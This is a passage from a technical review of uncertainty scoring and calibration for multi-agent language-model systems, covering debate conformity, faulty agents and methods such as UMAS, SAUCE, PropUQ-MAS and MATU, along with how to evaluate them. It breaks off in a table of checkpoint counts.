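CAGE-CAL, a method for correcting the vote share, compares the real run with a counterfactual one in which the same agents answer the same question without reading one another's messages. Each run becomes a graph with the agents as nodes. Links record who could read whom and how often two agents were right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. The graph also groups agents that share a model, a prompt style, an answer or a source of messages. A neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers. A second network uses both lists and the difference between them to estimate the probability that the group's answer is right.

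Suppose four of five agents settle on €200 after reading the searcher's message, but give four different amounts without it. The agreement came from the message, so confidence in that answer should fall. If they all answer €200 in both runs, comparing the runs does not show whether they agree because of good evidence or a shared flaw, but the record of joint failures on similar questions may.

Lin and colleagues' survey describes Huang and colleagues' method as calculating an effective number of votes by discounting those that depended on a message. Huang and colleagues write that the method outputs the probability itself, using a network that learns from labeled examples how much to discount.

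Averaged over all question sets and arrangements, CAGE-CAL had an AUROC of 83.6% and an ECE of 0.056. The plain vote share had 72.8% and 0.180, and the best earlier trained method had 73.5% and 0.071. The advantage remained on arrangements left out of the training data, where the AUROC was 82.2%. However, the counterfactual run contributed little. A version that used only the graph of the real run had an AUROC of 81.3%, and adding the second graph raised this to 81.9%. A team could probably get most of the benefit without running everything twice. It would still need marked examples, and the method also receives a label saying which set each question comes from, so its performance on a new kind of task is uncertain.

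### Conformity in debate

An agent that changes its answer after reading others' answers may be following them, or it might have changed its answer anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents 4,900 multiple-choice questions and studied the 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. When agents reconsidered their answers alone, they changed them 37% of the time. When an agent had kept its answer after reconsidering alone, it switched to another agent's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing only the others' choices.

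Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another. So conformity helped slightly more often than it hurt here. The outcome depended mostly on what the other agents had said. In a test with constructed answers, agents answered correctly 5.6% of the time when none of their four peers was right, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

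*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that agents revised their answers more often when their peers were unanimous than when they were split, whether the peers were all right or all wrong. Agents that revised their answers also lost more confidence when their peers were unanimous, so it may be worth passing on when an agent becomes less confident after changing its answer.

A false explanation can persuade agents to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise reject. In another test, Hao and colleagues gave an agent a correct answer, presented as its own earlier one, and showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. GPT-4o switched 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no reasons and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false explanation. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 20.0% and 37.2%. Every model they tested switched more often when given the false explanation. The rates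 would be lower in ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues had picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead.

A correct majority doesn't always protect an agent from this. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes an agent running on a 7-billion-parameter model, with four correct peers of the same size and one adversarial peer on a model twice as large. The agent followed the adversary, whose argument was more sophisticated. In another example, an agent accepted one long argument over several correct one-sentence ones. These single cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. In the refund team, a searcher that defends its €480 at length could persuade an analyst that has seen the right price.

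Models also seem to follow their peers more than people do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that in group discussions, models' changes of answer tracked the rest of the group's views more closely than people's did. In the model groups, a single agent that followed a wrong majority could erase the gain from working together.

Telling agents to think independently is not an easy fix. Hao and colleagues could predict fairly well which agents would switch answers (AUROC 80.4%), but were much worse at predicting harmful switches (66.1%). When they urged the agents most likely to switch to think independently, both helpful and harmful switches became rarer, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

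### One faulty agent

A faulty agent does limited damage if it can only vote. With five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time on a yes/no question, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If one of them is always wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, and the figure drops to 65.2%. When the others can read the faulty agent's messages, those messages may change their votes as well.

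How far a faulty agent's message spreads depends on how the agents are arranged. In a chain of 20, a wrong first answer reaches all 19 later agents, and in a debate every agent reads it in the second round. In a hub arrangement, an ordinary member's error reaches only the hub. But if the hub is faulty and the system uses only its answer, the other 19 agents cannot outvote it. The refund chain has the same weakness, because its result depends on what the last agent approves.

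Experiments with weak agents give a rough idea of the size of the effect. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had teams of three small, older models vote before and after a debate. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the accuracy of a team of two Llama 3.1 8B agents and one weaker Mistral 7B agent fell from 51.8% to 43.6% after debating. Accuracy fell less for three Llama agents, from 61.6% to 57.8%. For two GPT-4o mini agents with the same Mistral agent, it fell two points, within the margin of error.

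A stronger agent can also lose an argument to weaker ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a team that combined Qwen3-4B with two weaker models judged 84.5% of answers correctly after debating, compared with 87.8% for Qwen3-4B alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B did almost as well as one. Debate ended once all three agreed, so they never lost a correct verdict they shared at the start. When they disagreed at first, the correct agent gave in to wrong arguments in 35–40% of cases.

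### When several agents do help

Voting helps most when errors vary from one attempt to the next, even if all the agents use the same model. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, a single Llama agent solved 76.4% of school mathematics problems, and a vote of three solved 87.6%. Debating afterwards lowered accuracy to 84.2%. Hao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Choi and others, which found that much of the improvement attributed to debate comes from the initial vote. Hao and colleagues' own results support this. Voting after a full exchange of arguments gave the right answer on 77.35% of questions, the same as voting after each agent had reconsidered alone, but the exchange used 57% more tokens.

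Debate clearly helps on some tasks. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, 54.7% of the agents that were wrong alone were right after a debate, compared with 24.9% in the hub arrangement, where almost no agent reads the others' output. The share that went from right to wrong was about 6% in both, so debate corrected more errors without creating more new ones. An agent can follow a calculation and find where it fails, but it is much harder to find the fault in a misconception that sounds true. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, a team of one GPT-4o mini and two Llama agents also improved on these problems, from 88.4% to 92.8%.

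Debate also works only if at least one agent has the right answer and the others accept it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that, in logic puzzles, agents in a correct majority kept their answer more than 97% of the time. The benefit of debate depended on whether agents could overturn a wrong consensus.

A diverse team is more likely to include an agent with the right answer, but different brand names are a poor indicator of diversity. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges failed on the same items. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models made much more independent errors. The errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight one had an average correlation of 0.07.

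Despite that independence, adding weaker models can make a panel less accurate if they are wrong much more often. On RewardBench, the three-judge panel of GPT, Claude and Grok beat the mixed panel of eleven, 93.3% to 91.5%. On a set of safety comparisons, where the strong models had little advantage in accuracy, the mixed panel won, 71.3% to 68.0%. A designer therefore has to measure both accuracy and shared errors on examples with known answers before choosing a team. Better vote counting cannot make up for a poor choice. Of the established ways of weighting judges that Kohli tried, the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

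Using specialist agents may help. Lin and colleagues' survey includes work by Martinez (2026) in which a panel of specialists answered medical questions and checked one another's answers for consistency. The panel was better calibrated because the specialists' errors were more independent than those of copies of one generalist. The survey also cites experiments by Zhu and others in which a diverse panel and well-calibrated stated confidence made debate work.

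For the refund, the most useful way to vary the agents would be to give them different sources. Five reviewers running on five different models will all approve €200 if they work from the same public price list.

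## Scoring the uncertainty of the whole system

Even a team with varied sources makes mistakes, so the company needs a score that shows which payments to check. The simplest score applies an uncertainty measure for single answers to the team's final message. Li and colleagues found that this can fail even when the team does well. In one of their tests, GPT-4o mini alone solved 57.0% of GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with very large numbers, and a team of four solved 60.5%. But the AUROC was only 52.6% for the sequence log-probability of the team's final message and 45.3% for its perplexity, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

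This may be partly because agents become more confident as they talk. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems*, had copies of the small model Qwen3-4B debate for up to 15 rounds. The agents gave higher and higher probabilities to their own words, whether they were right or wrong. The gap in probability between right and wrong answers vanished, and the AUROC of the last round's log-likelihood fell towards 50%, which is chance level.

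A score for the whole system therefore has to use more than the last message. UMAS uses every message in a single run, and a method called MATU compares several complete runs of the same task.

### UMAS: every message in one run

Suppose two analysts each work out the refund, read each other's answer and revise their own. UMAS computes a score for the pair as follows.

1. It takes the sequence log-probability c of every message. These values are negative, and a value closer to zero means more confidence.
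2. Each agent also has a running confidence d. In the first round, d equals c.
3. In later rounds, UMAS compares each peer's previous running confidence with the agent's own: r = (d_peer − d_own) / d_own. Because d_own is negative, r is negative if the peer was more confident.
4. The sigmoid function σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)) turns each r into a number between 0 and 1. The trust weight w is 1 minus the average of these numbers over all peers, so confident peers give a higher weight.
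5. The running confidence becomes (1 − w) · d_own + w · c, where c belongs to the agent's new message.
6. The system score is the average of −d over all messages in all rounds. A higher score means more uncertainty.

Say the analysts' first messages have log-probabilities of −20 and −10, and both revised messages have −8.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| First message | −20 | −10 |
| Revised message | −8 | −8 |
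| Peer's relative confidence, r | −0.5 | 1 |
| σ(r) | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Trust weight, w | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Updated confidence | −12.5 | −9.5 |

Analyst A revised after reading a more confident peer, so its running confidence moves most of the way to the new value. Analyst B read a less confident peer, so its running confidence stays closer to the old value. The system score is (20 + 10 + 12.5 + 9.5) / 4, or about 13.0. Without the credibility update, it would be (20 + 10 + 8 + 8) / 4 = 11.5. The update makes the team look less certain because it moves each analyst's running confidence only part of the way to the new value.

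Li and colleagues describe a case in which the trust weight approaches 1 and the new confidence replaces the old one, but the formula cannot produce this result. Both confidences are negative, so r is always above −1 and the weight stays below 0.73. Every revised message therefore keeps at least a quarter of the agent's earlier confidence. When peers are equally confident, the weight is exactly 0.5.

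### How well UMAS works

Li and colleagues used two kinds of team. In one, three agents debated for three rounds. The other was DyLAN, a system of four agents in which a ranking step picks the best answers and drops weaker contributors during the work. Each team answered about 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), algebra (AQUA-RAT), medicine (MedMCQA), programming (MBPP) and arithmetic (GSM-Hard). The table shows the average AUROC over the ten combinations of team and benchmark. The second column gives the single-answer measure with the highest average for each model.

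| Model | Best measure on the final message | UMAS without credibility update | Full UMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 63.0% | 70.3% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.9% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 68.9% | 73.1% | 75.8% |

On the two older models, a simpler measure beat UMAS in three of 20 settings. For Llama 4 Scout with DyLAN on programming, perplexity reached 58.6% and UMAS 57.0%. The other two losses were on GPT-4o mini, to SentSAR, which weighs sampled answers by their similarity and probability. A version of SentSAR that compares only the extracted final answers beat UMAS by 77.6% to 74.4% for debates on MMLU-Pro, and by 72.7% to 72.3% for DyLAN on medical questions. An AUROC near 75% on 200 questions has a standard error of about four points, so each of these losses, like many of the wins, is weak evidence by itself, and the averages are better evidence.

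Most of the gain came from averaging over the whole run, which also helped other measures. Across the same 20 settings, averaging raised the score for perplexity from 56.0% to 67.7% and for token entropy from 61.7% to 65.2%. Semantic entropy gained one point and stayed near chance. A team that already logs token probabilities could therefore get much of the benefit without a credibility formula.

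The credibility update added another 4.6 points for Llama 4 Scout and 2.5 for GPT-4o mini, but it is doubtful that judging peers produced the gain. Li and colleagues also replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes the numbers for an agent's peers add up to 1. In a debate among three agents, each has two peers, so the average and the trust weight are always 0.5, and this version, as defined, ignores credibility. Yet on debates over four benchmarks it averaged 75.3% for Llama 4 Scout and 73.0% for GPT-4o mini, slightly above the sigmoid's 74.9% and 72.8%. The comparison left out GSM-Hard, where the credibility update had some of its largest effects.

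A fixed weight still changes the score because it carries early confidence into later rounds. With a weight of 0.5 and three rounds, the first round accounts for 58% of the system score, the second for 25% and the third for 17%. Agents write their first messages before reading anyone else's, so those messages may show more clearly how hard the question was. That would be consistent with the long debates, where late confidence became useless.

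*CUSP* (2026), a study of multi-agent reasoning with more than one kind of input, also casts doubt on weighting by confidence. When it combined the agents' uncertainty over complete runs, a plain average across agents gave a higher AUROC than a weighted one, by 0.9 points when it averaged over time and by 1.9 when it took the maximum. On single answers, weighting helped a group of large models and a group of commercial ones but slightly hurt a group of three small models.

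### Choosing among several runs

A system score can also help choose an answer. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mini teams do each task five times and kept the answer from the run with the lowest UMAS score. On algebra, the accuracy of debates rose from 83.7% to 96.3%. The smallest gain was for DyLAN on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy rose from 71.0% to 76.5%.

Much of this came from having five runs to choose from. On the algebra debates, the version of SentSAR described above already reached 93.7% accuracy, so UMAS added at most 2.6 points. The experiment also did not test a simple majority vote over the five final answers, which would need the same five runs but no token probabilities.

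### Confident agents are not always credible

UMAS treats a confident peer as a credible one, which Li and colleagues call a heuristic, not a way to detect truth. The heuristic can fail, as one of their own examples shows. Three GPT-4o mini agents had to work out how many transactions an investor should make when each one costs a fee. Only the least confident agent, with a log-probability of −262, gave the right answer, 10, in the first round. The other two answered 5 (−144) and 20 (−60).

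Next, the agent that had answered 20 switched to 10, with a log-probability of −183. Because both of its peers had been much less confident, UMAS gave the revision a trust weight of only 0.11 and set the agent's running confidence to −74. High confidence was appropriate because the revised answer was right, but nearly all of it came from the agent's confidence in the wrong answer it had just given up. The calculation would have been the same if the agent had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

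UMAS cannot distinguish these cases because it does not compare the content of the answers. If one analyst is sure of €150 and the other is equally sure of €200, the score is the same as if both were sure of €150. Message length also affects the score, as it does for a single answer.

The method also assumes that agents cooperate and have similar roles. When one agent proposes and another criticizes, the critic may be very confident that the proposal is wrong, and UMAS would count this as confidence in the result. The original refund chain would have nothing to update, because the searcher, the analyst and the reviewer each write one message and never revise it. UMAS would just average three log-probabilities, all probably high.

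### Adding agreement to the score

SAUCE, the method of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, does compare the answers. After each round t, it computes the share Mₜ of agents that give the most common answer and the average token entropy Rₜ of their messages. It then updates a running belief μ:

μₜ = λμₜ₋₁ + αₜ (Mₜ − λμₜ₋₁), where αₜ = vₜ / (vₜ + Rₜ)

Here λ is below 1, and a smaller λ makes the belief fade faster between rounds. The term vₜ measures how uncertain the belief still is. When the agents' token entropy is high, αₜ is small and their agreement counts for less. The update rule is that of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. The final uncertainty score is the negative of the average of μ over the rounds.

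The order of events affects this score. In a simplified example, α stays at 0.5, λ is 0.9, and the belief starts at 0. In one three-round debate, three agents agree in the first two rounds and then split 2–1. In another, they split 2–1 in the first round and then agree in the next two. Average agreement is 89% in both debates, but the average belief is 0.63 in the first and 0.59 in the second. Early agreement raises the average more because it stays in the belief for more rounds. This seems sensible, because the agents can't yet copy one another in the first round.

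Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested SAUCE on debate and DyLAN with five models. Its average AUROC ranged from 68.4% for GPT-5.4-mini to 76.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and it beat the best alternative by 4.9 to 10.5 points. For Qwen3-4B debates on MMLU-Pro, AUROC was 58.4% using agreement in the last round, 68.6% using average agreement over the rounds, and 77.1% using SAUCE. Combining agreement and entropy without SAUCE's step-by-step update gave only 68.4%. SAUCE did much worse on BBEH-mini, a set of very hard reasoning tasks, where its AUROC for GPT-5.4-mini teams was 50.1% with debate and 47.4% with DyLAN.

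SAUCE requires all agents to answer the same question in every round. It could score a panel of analysts, but it has no natural way to measure agreement between a searcher that reports a price and a reviewer that approves a payment.

### Adding inherited errors to the score

A team with different roles can use *PropUQ-MAS*, which follows errors from message to message. If u is the chance that an agent makes a new mistake, its output is wrong with probability

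r = 1 − (1 − u) · (1 − a₁r₁) · (1 − a₂r₂) · …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the error probabilities of the messages it read, and a₁, a₂ and so on are how far it accepted each of them. The receiving agent reports the values of a itself.

One of the paper's cases concerns four painters who each work three eighths of a day for three weeks. Each works 189 hours, but two of three expert agents divided this by four and answered 47.25. The summarizing agent followed them. It reported an uncertainty of 0.10 about its own work and an acceptance of 0.90 for each wrong answer and 0.30 for the right one. The experts' own uncertainties were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, so

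r = 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.20) × (1 − 0.90 × 0.30) × (1 − 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 0.47

The summarizer's own score gave little reason to doubt the answer, while the total of 0.47 would probably have prompted a check. But the formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent, and here both experts made the same error. If they could only be wrong together, the total would be about 0.35. The total can be read as a probability only to the extent that the agents' reports are accurate and the independence assumption holds.

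The reported acceptance helps predict whether errors spread. When a sender was wrong, receivers repeated the error 5% of the time in the group with the lowest reported acceptance and 97% in the group with the highest. Starting from sequence probabilities, the method raised AUROC on medical questions from 75.4% to 84.2% for a four-agent chain running on Qwen3-8B. But with the same starting scores, it lowered AUROC for two of three models on school mathematics with a summarizer and three experts.

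### MATU: comparing several runs

*Every Response Counts* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents MATU, which repeats the whole task and measures how much the runs differ. It needs no probabilities or reports from the agents. In the main tests, the agents did each task ten times, with enough random sampling for the runs to vary.

A text-embedding model first turns every step, including tool results, into a vector (a list of numbers), so that steps with similar meanings have similar vectors. MATU then arranges the vectors in a three-way table by agent, step and run. The table is uneven because one run may need four steps and another nine. If the runs are consistent, a few shared patterns should reproduce most of the table. MATU fits these patterns and uses the remaining error as its uncertainty score.

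A table has low rank if a few patterns can reproduce it. For example, suppose each run has a single step, described by two numbers.

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every row is a multiple of (1, 1), with multipliers 2, 1 and 3. This one pattern reproduces the table exactly, so the table has rank one and the misfit is zero. If run 3 were (1, −1) instead, the best single pattern would still be (1, 1), but it could not reproduce any part of run 3, so the best multiplier for that run would be 0. The squared misfit would then be 1² + (−1)² = 2. Adding (1, −1) as a second pattern would bring it back to zero.

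For tables with uneven lengths, MATU uses a method called PARAFAC2. Let Xₖ be the table of steps for one agent in one run, with one row per step. The method looks for an approximation

Xₖ ≈ Uₖ Sₖ Vᵀ

where V contains the patterns that all agents and runs share, Sₖ contains the strength of each pattern for this agent and run, and Uₖ describes how the patterns appear over the steps. Uₖ can have any number of rows, which allows for different lengths, but the product UₖᵀUₖ must be the same for every k. MATU fits the table with one pattern, then with two, and so on up to a set limit, and adds up the misfits.

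Chen and colleagues interpret the misfit as a variance, which measures how far the runs differ from their consensus. This is only roughly right, because extra patterns can also absorb disagreement. In the example, two patterns fit perfectly even though run 3 differs from the others. If half the runs of a refund settled on €150 and half on €200, two patterns might capture the split, and the disagreement would show up mainly in the misfit when only one pattern is used.

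### How well MATU works

Chen and colleagues tested three multi-agent systems. In CAMEL, two agents talk in the roles of user and assistant. AutoGen uses an orchestrator, and AnyMac picks the next agent as the task proceeds. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics), MoreHopQA (questions that combine several facts) and MMLU without its mathematics subjects. Each cell of the table gives MATU's AUROC in per cent, with the best alternative's AUROC in the same setting in brackets.

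| System and benchmark | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, MATH | 68.0 (58.3) | 70.9 (67.8) | 73.5 (56.2) |
| CAMEL, MoreHopQA | 55.6 (54.8) | 65.3 (57.7) | 63.2 (56.7) |
| CAMEL, MMLU | 56.0 (53.7) | 71.5 (68.5) | 70.8 (62.1) |
| AutoGen, MATH | 65.8 (60.8) | 71.5 (65.2) | 75.4 (63.3) |
| AutoGen, MoreHopQA | 58.2 (56.0) | 63.9 (58.1) | 59.9 (55.2) |
| AutoGen, MMLU | 62.8 (59.8) | 73.2 (71.9) | 59.5 (57.8) |
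| AnyMac, MATH | 66.8 (63.6) | 69.7 (66.0) | 71.2 (65.8) |
| AnyMac, MoreHopQA | 56.7 (54.6) | 64.6 (62.4) | 62.6 (61.6) |
| AnyMac, MMLU | 59.3 (56.4) | 58.2 (55.5) | 55.0 (53.8) |

MATU led in all 27 settings, by 4.6 points on average. The alternatives included P(True), agreement among the ten final answers, and SAUP, both for one run and averaged over all ten. But the alternatives were close to guessing, which made a lead easier to get, and MATU averaged only 64.8%. It did worst with GPT-4o, at 61.0%. With GPT-4o on CAMEL, it reached 56.0% on MMLU and 55.6% on MoreHopQA, too low to be much use in deciding which answers to check.

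The GPT-4o results on MMLU are also odd because the accuracy-rejection figures for near-random scores imply that CAMEL was right on about a third of these questions with GPT-4o but about three quarters with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. This gap suggests a problem with how the team gave its final answers or how the judging model, GPT-5, marked them. Wrong labels would lower the AUROC of any uncertainty score, so these results may not be a fair test of MATU.

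MATU is better than step-by-step measures at ignoring differences between runs that don't affect the answer. On one geometry problem, all ten runs found the right answer, some directly, some after correcting a mistake and some with many extra steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, MATU gave the problem an uncertainty of 0.05, while SAUP gave it 0.88 because the longer runs contained more steps with some entropy.

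MATU's average uncertainty score also rose sharply, from 0.13 to 0.92, when Chen and colleagues gave agents prompts written for mathematics and then asked them general-knowledge questions. SAUP's average rose from 0.29 to 0.46. A company could use such a jump as a sign that a team is working on tasks it wasn't designed for. Within the mismatched setting, MATU's AUROC was 67.7%.

The fitted patterns may help locate a mistake. In one number problem, the assistant sometimes added up the digits of all solutions instead of only the distinct values. One pattern was on average 2.3 times as strong in the wrong runs as in the right ones. This is a single case, and interpreting the pattern required knowing which runs were wrong.

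### One run or many

The main practical differences lie in what each score needs and what it misses.

| | UMAS | SAUCE | PropUQ-MAS | MATU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 in the tests |
| Access needed | Probability of every written token | Most likely tokens and their probabilities | An uncertainty score and reported acceptance for each message | Text of every step |
| Suitable teams | Agents that revise their answers | Agents that answer the same question | Any message structure | Any message structure |
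| What it misses | Confident errors and confident disagreement | Errors that all agents share | Errors about which no agent reports doubt | Errors that recur in every run |

UMAS adds almost no time to a run. In a Llama 4 Scout debate on MMLU-Pro, a run took 84 seconds and the UMAS calculation took 0.14 milliseconds. Measures that sampled the final answer several times raised the running time to 127 seconds. MATU needs ten complete runs, plus the embeddings and the fitting. The runs can be done in parallel, so the delay may be much less than tenfold, but the model calls still cost about ten times as much.

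UMAS scores individual runs, so it can rank several runs of the same task, as in the experiment on choosing answers. MATU gives all ten runs of a task one shared score. If seven runs end with €150 and three with €200, that score may indicate that the task is uncertain, but not which amount to pay. *PropUQ-MAS* also criticizes MATU because its score is available only after the runs have finished.

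The published averages don't show whether UMAS or MATU ranks failures better, because they come from different models, tasks and teams. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did test MATU, which averaged between 56.6% and 62.2% depending on the model. But they gave it only one run to keep the amount of computation equal, which removes the comparison between runs that MATU depends on.

Neither UMAS nor MATU gives a probability of failure. The 13.0 in the example with two analysts is an average of negative log-probabilities, and MATU's score is a total distance between vectors. To turn such a score U into a probability, a team can fit a curve to past tasks with known outcomes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this for SAUCE with Platt scaling, which for an uncertainty score has the form

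P(right) = σ(b − aU)

Suppose past refunds gave a = 0.3 and b = 5 for UMAS. A score of 13.0 would then mean a 75% chance that the refund is right, and 11.5 would mean 82%. These numbers would hold only for similar tasks and the same team. A new prompt that made the agents write longer messages would raise U even if they made no more mistakes.

Fitting a curve cannot correct an error that does not affect the uncertainty score. If the searcher opens the public price list in every run, UMAS and MATU will give the incorrect €200 refund the same low uncertainty as a correct one.

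## Testing whether an uncertainty measure works

To find out how often a score misses such errors, a company has to test it on recorded runs with known outcomes. It lets the agents do a few hundred tasks, marks each result right or wrong, and checks how well the score predicts the marks. Several mistakes in this procedure can make a useless score look good.

### Who marks the runs

A program can grade many tasks. When Li and colleagues tested UMAS, they compared each team's final answer with the correct one and ran the team's code against test cases. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) takes its labels from the checking programs of three agent benchmarks, one of which covers software repair.

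Free text is harder to mark, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity q₁, the share of right results it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of wrong results it rejects. Suppose 70% of refunds are right, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. It will accept 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5% of them. If people mark a sample of the same refunds, the company can estimate both rates and recover the true share θ from the accepted share p:

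θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = 0.525 / 0.75 = 0.70

The two rates may differ between the systems being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same correction for several models can reverse which one looks better. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes.

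When testing an uncertainty score, it matters most whether the judge's mistakes are related to the score. Unrelated mistakes pull every AUROC towards 50%. With the judge above, a true AUROC of 80% would measure about 74% and one of 70% about 66%, so the better score would still rank higher. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that related mistakes are worse. Suppose the searcher and the judge run on the same model and both rely on the public price list. The searcher is confident about €480, the judge accepts the €200 refund, and a wrong payment counts as evidence that confidence goes with success.

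Santilli and colleagues use answer length as their main example. Sequence probability favors short answers, and so does a common way of marking by word overlap, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to whether the answers are correct. When they compared eight uncertainty measures under seven ways of marking, the ranking of the measures changed with the marking method. Answer length, used as an uncertainty score, did well under word overlap but came last under language-model judges. On 450 answers that people had also marked, the language-model judges agreed best with the human marks. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend these judges, but only after checking them against human marks, and warn that using one model for both the judging and the uncertainty score could inflate the result.

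### Longer runs fail more often

An agent that struggles with a task usually takes more steps, so the number of steps predicts failure by itself. Suppose 80 of 100 refund runs take three steps and 60 of those succeed, while the other 20 take six steps and only five succeed. A score that just counts steps has an AUROC of 68%, although it can't tell a good three-step run from a bad one. If a score adds up uncertainty over the steps, part of its AUROC will also come from the number of steps.

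*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measured this effect in two simulated text worlds and a simulated web shop. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, learned to state at each step the probability that the whole run would succeed. The table compares the AUROC of these probabilities with that of a predictor that saw only the step number and output length. The last column shows the trained model's AUROC after a statistical correction for step number and output length.

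| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only | After training, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 51.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% | 62.6% |
| TextWorld | 57.8% | 72.2% | 85.5% | 67.7% |
| WebShop | 46.2% | 85.0% | 79.9% | 81.1% |

So training taught the model something beyond length, but in two of the three environments a monitor could have ranked steps better by ignoring the model's statements.

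A fair test therefore compares each score with a baseline that uses only the step number. The baseline must not use the run's total length, because nobody knows after the second step whether a refund will take three steps or six. In a test by Lin and colleagues with a six-step limit, three-step runs succeeded 77.1% of the time, while runs that reached the limit succeeded only 13.3% of the time. Adding total length to the baseline raised its AUROC from 56.2% to 64.5%, but total length is known only when the run ends.

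Results by fraction of the run have a similar limitation, because a monitor can't tell how much of a run is complete while it is still in progress. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models research hard questions, mostly on the web. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 85% at the last step, but no measure they tried exceeded 60% halfway through the run, and all were still below 70% at 90% of the way. They suggest that agents often drop one line of search for another, so early confidence may refer to a path they later abandon. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents explicitly changed direction in 86.8% of runs. This is strong evidence against relying on early confidence in such tasks, although a language model marked the answers.

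### Calibration during a run

Lin and colleagues propose a measure for estimates made while the agent is still working. At each checkpoint t, let R̂(hₜ) be the estimated probability that the run will succeed, given its history hₜ so far, and let Y be 1 if it does succeed and 0 if it fails. The trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) sorts the checkpoints of all runs into bins by R̂ and computes

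TC-ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |average Y in bin m − average R̂ in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of checkpoints in bin m and n is the total. It is the ordinary ECE applied to checkpoints, and it needs only the final outcome of each run, with no labels for individual steps. Long runs count for more because they have more checkpoints. A second version gives every run the same total weight.

Pooling all the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose the checkpoints are the first and fourth steps, and an agent always gives a 60% chance of success. Of 100 runs, 70 succeed. Fifty of the runs are still going at the fourth step, and 20 of these succeed. The success rate over all 150 forecasts is (70 + 20) / 150 = 60%, so TC-ECE is zero. But the forecasts are 10 points too low at the first step and 20 points too high at the fourth, when a warning would matter most.

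One remedy is to compute the error separately for each step and report the average and the largest value. The largest value needs care, because binned errors come out too high in small groups, and few runs reach the late steps. Lin and colleagues therefore compare it with the values that a perfectly calibrated predictor would produce on the same checkpoints. They also report the signed gap

g(t) = average estimate at step t − success rate of the runs that reach step t

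which is positive for overconfidence. In the example, it is −0.10 at the first step and +0.20 at the fourth. It also needs far fewer runs than a binned error.

Counting checkpoints overstates the amount of evidence. Ten runs of 50 steps have 500 checkpoints but only ten outcomes. If half of the runs succeed, treating the checkpoints as independent gives the success rate a standard error of about two percentage points, when the correct figure is about 16. To avoid this error, Lin and colleagues resample whole runs and refit any trained estimator on each resample. Refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for two of the trained estimators.

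The test is also distorted if the score already decides when the agent stops, because the records then lack the later checkpoints of every run stopped this way. The company has to switch off this control during the test or correct for the missing data.

### Tests on short tasks

Lin and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answer 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles. At each step, the model also output its confidence in the current action and its estimate of the probability that its final answer would be right. The runs had 954 checkpoints, about three each, and 65.7% of the final answers were right.

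| Estimate of success | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.125 | 0.251 | 59.1% |
| Stated probability, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 58.8% |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 63.0% |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 56.2% |

The model's stated probability ranked checkpoints slightly better than the step number did, but it was worse as a probability. Neither difference was statistically reliable after Lin and colleagues corrected for their twelve comparisons. The better ranking by the product of step confidences remained reliable after this correction.

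The signed gaps show how much the pooled figures hide.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the step | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
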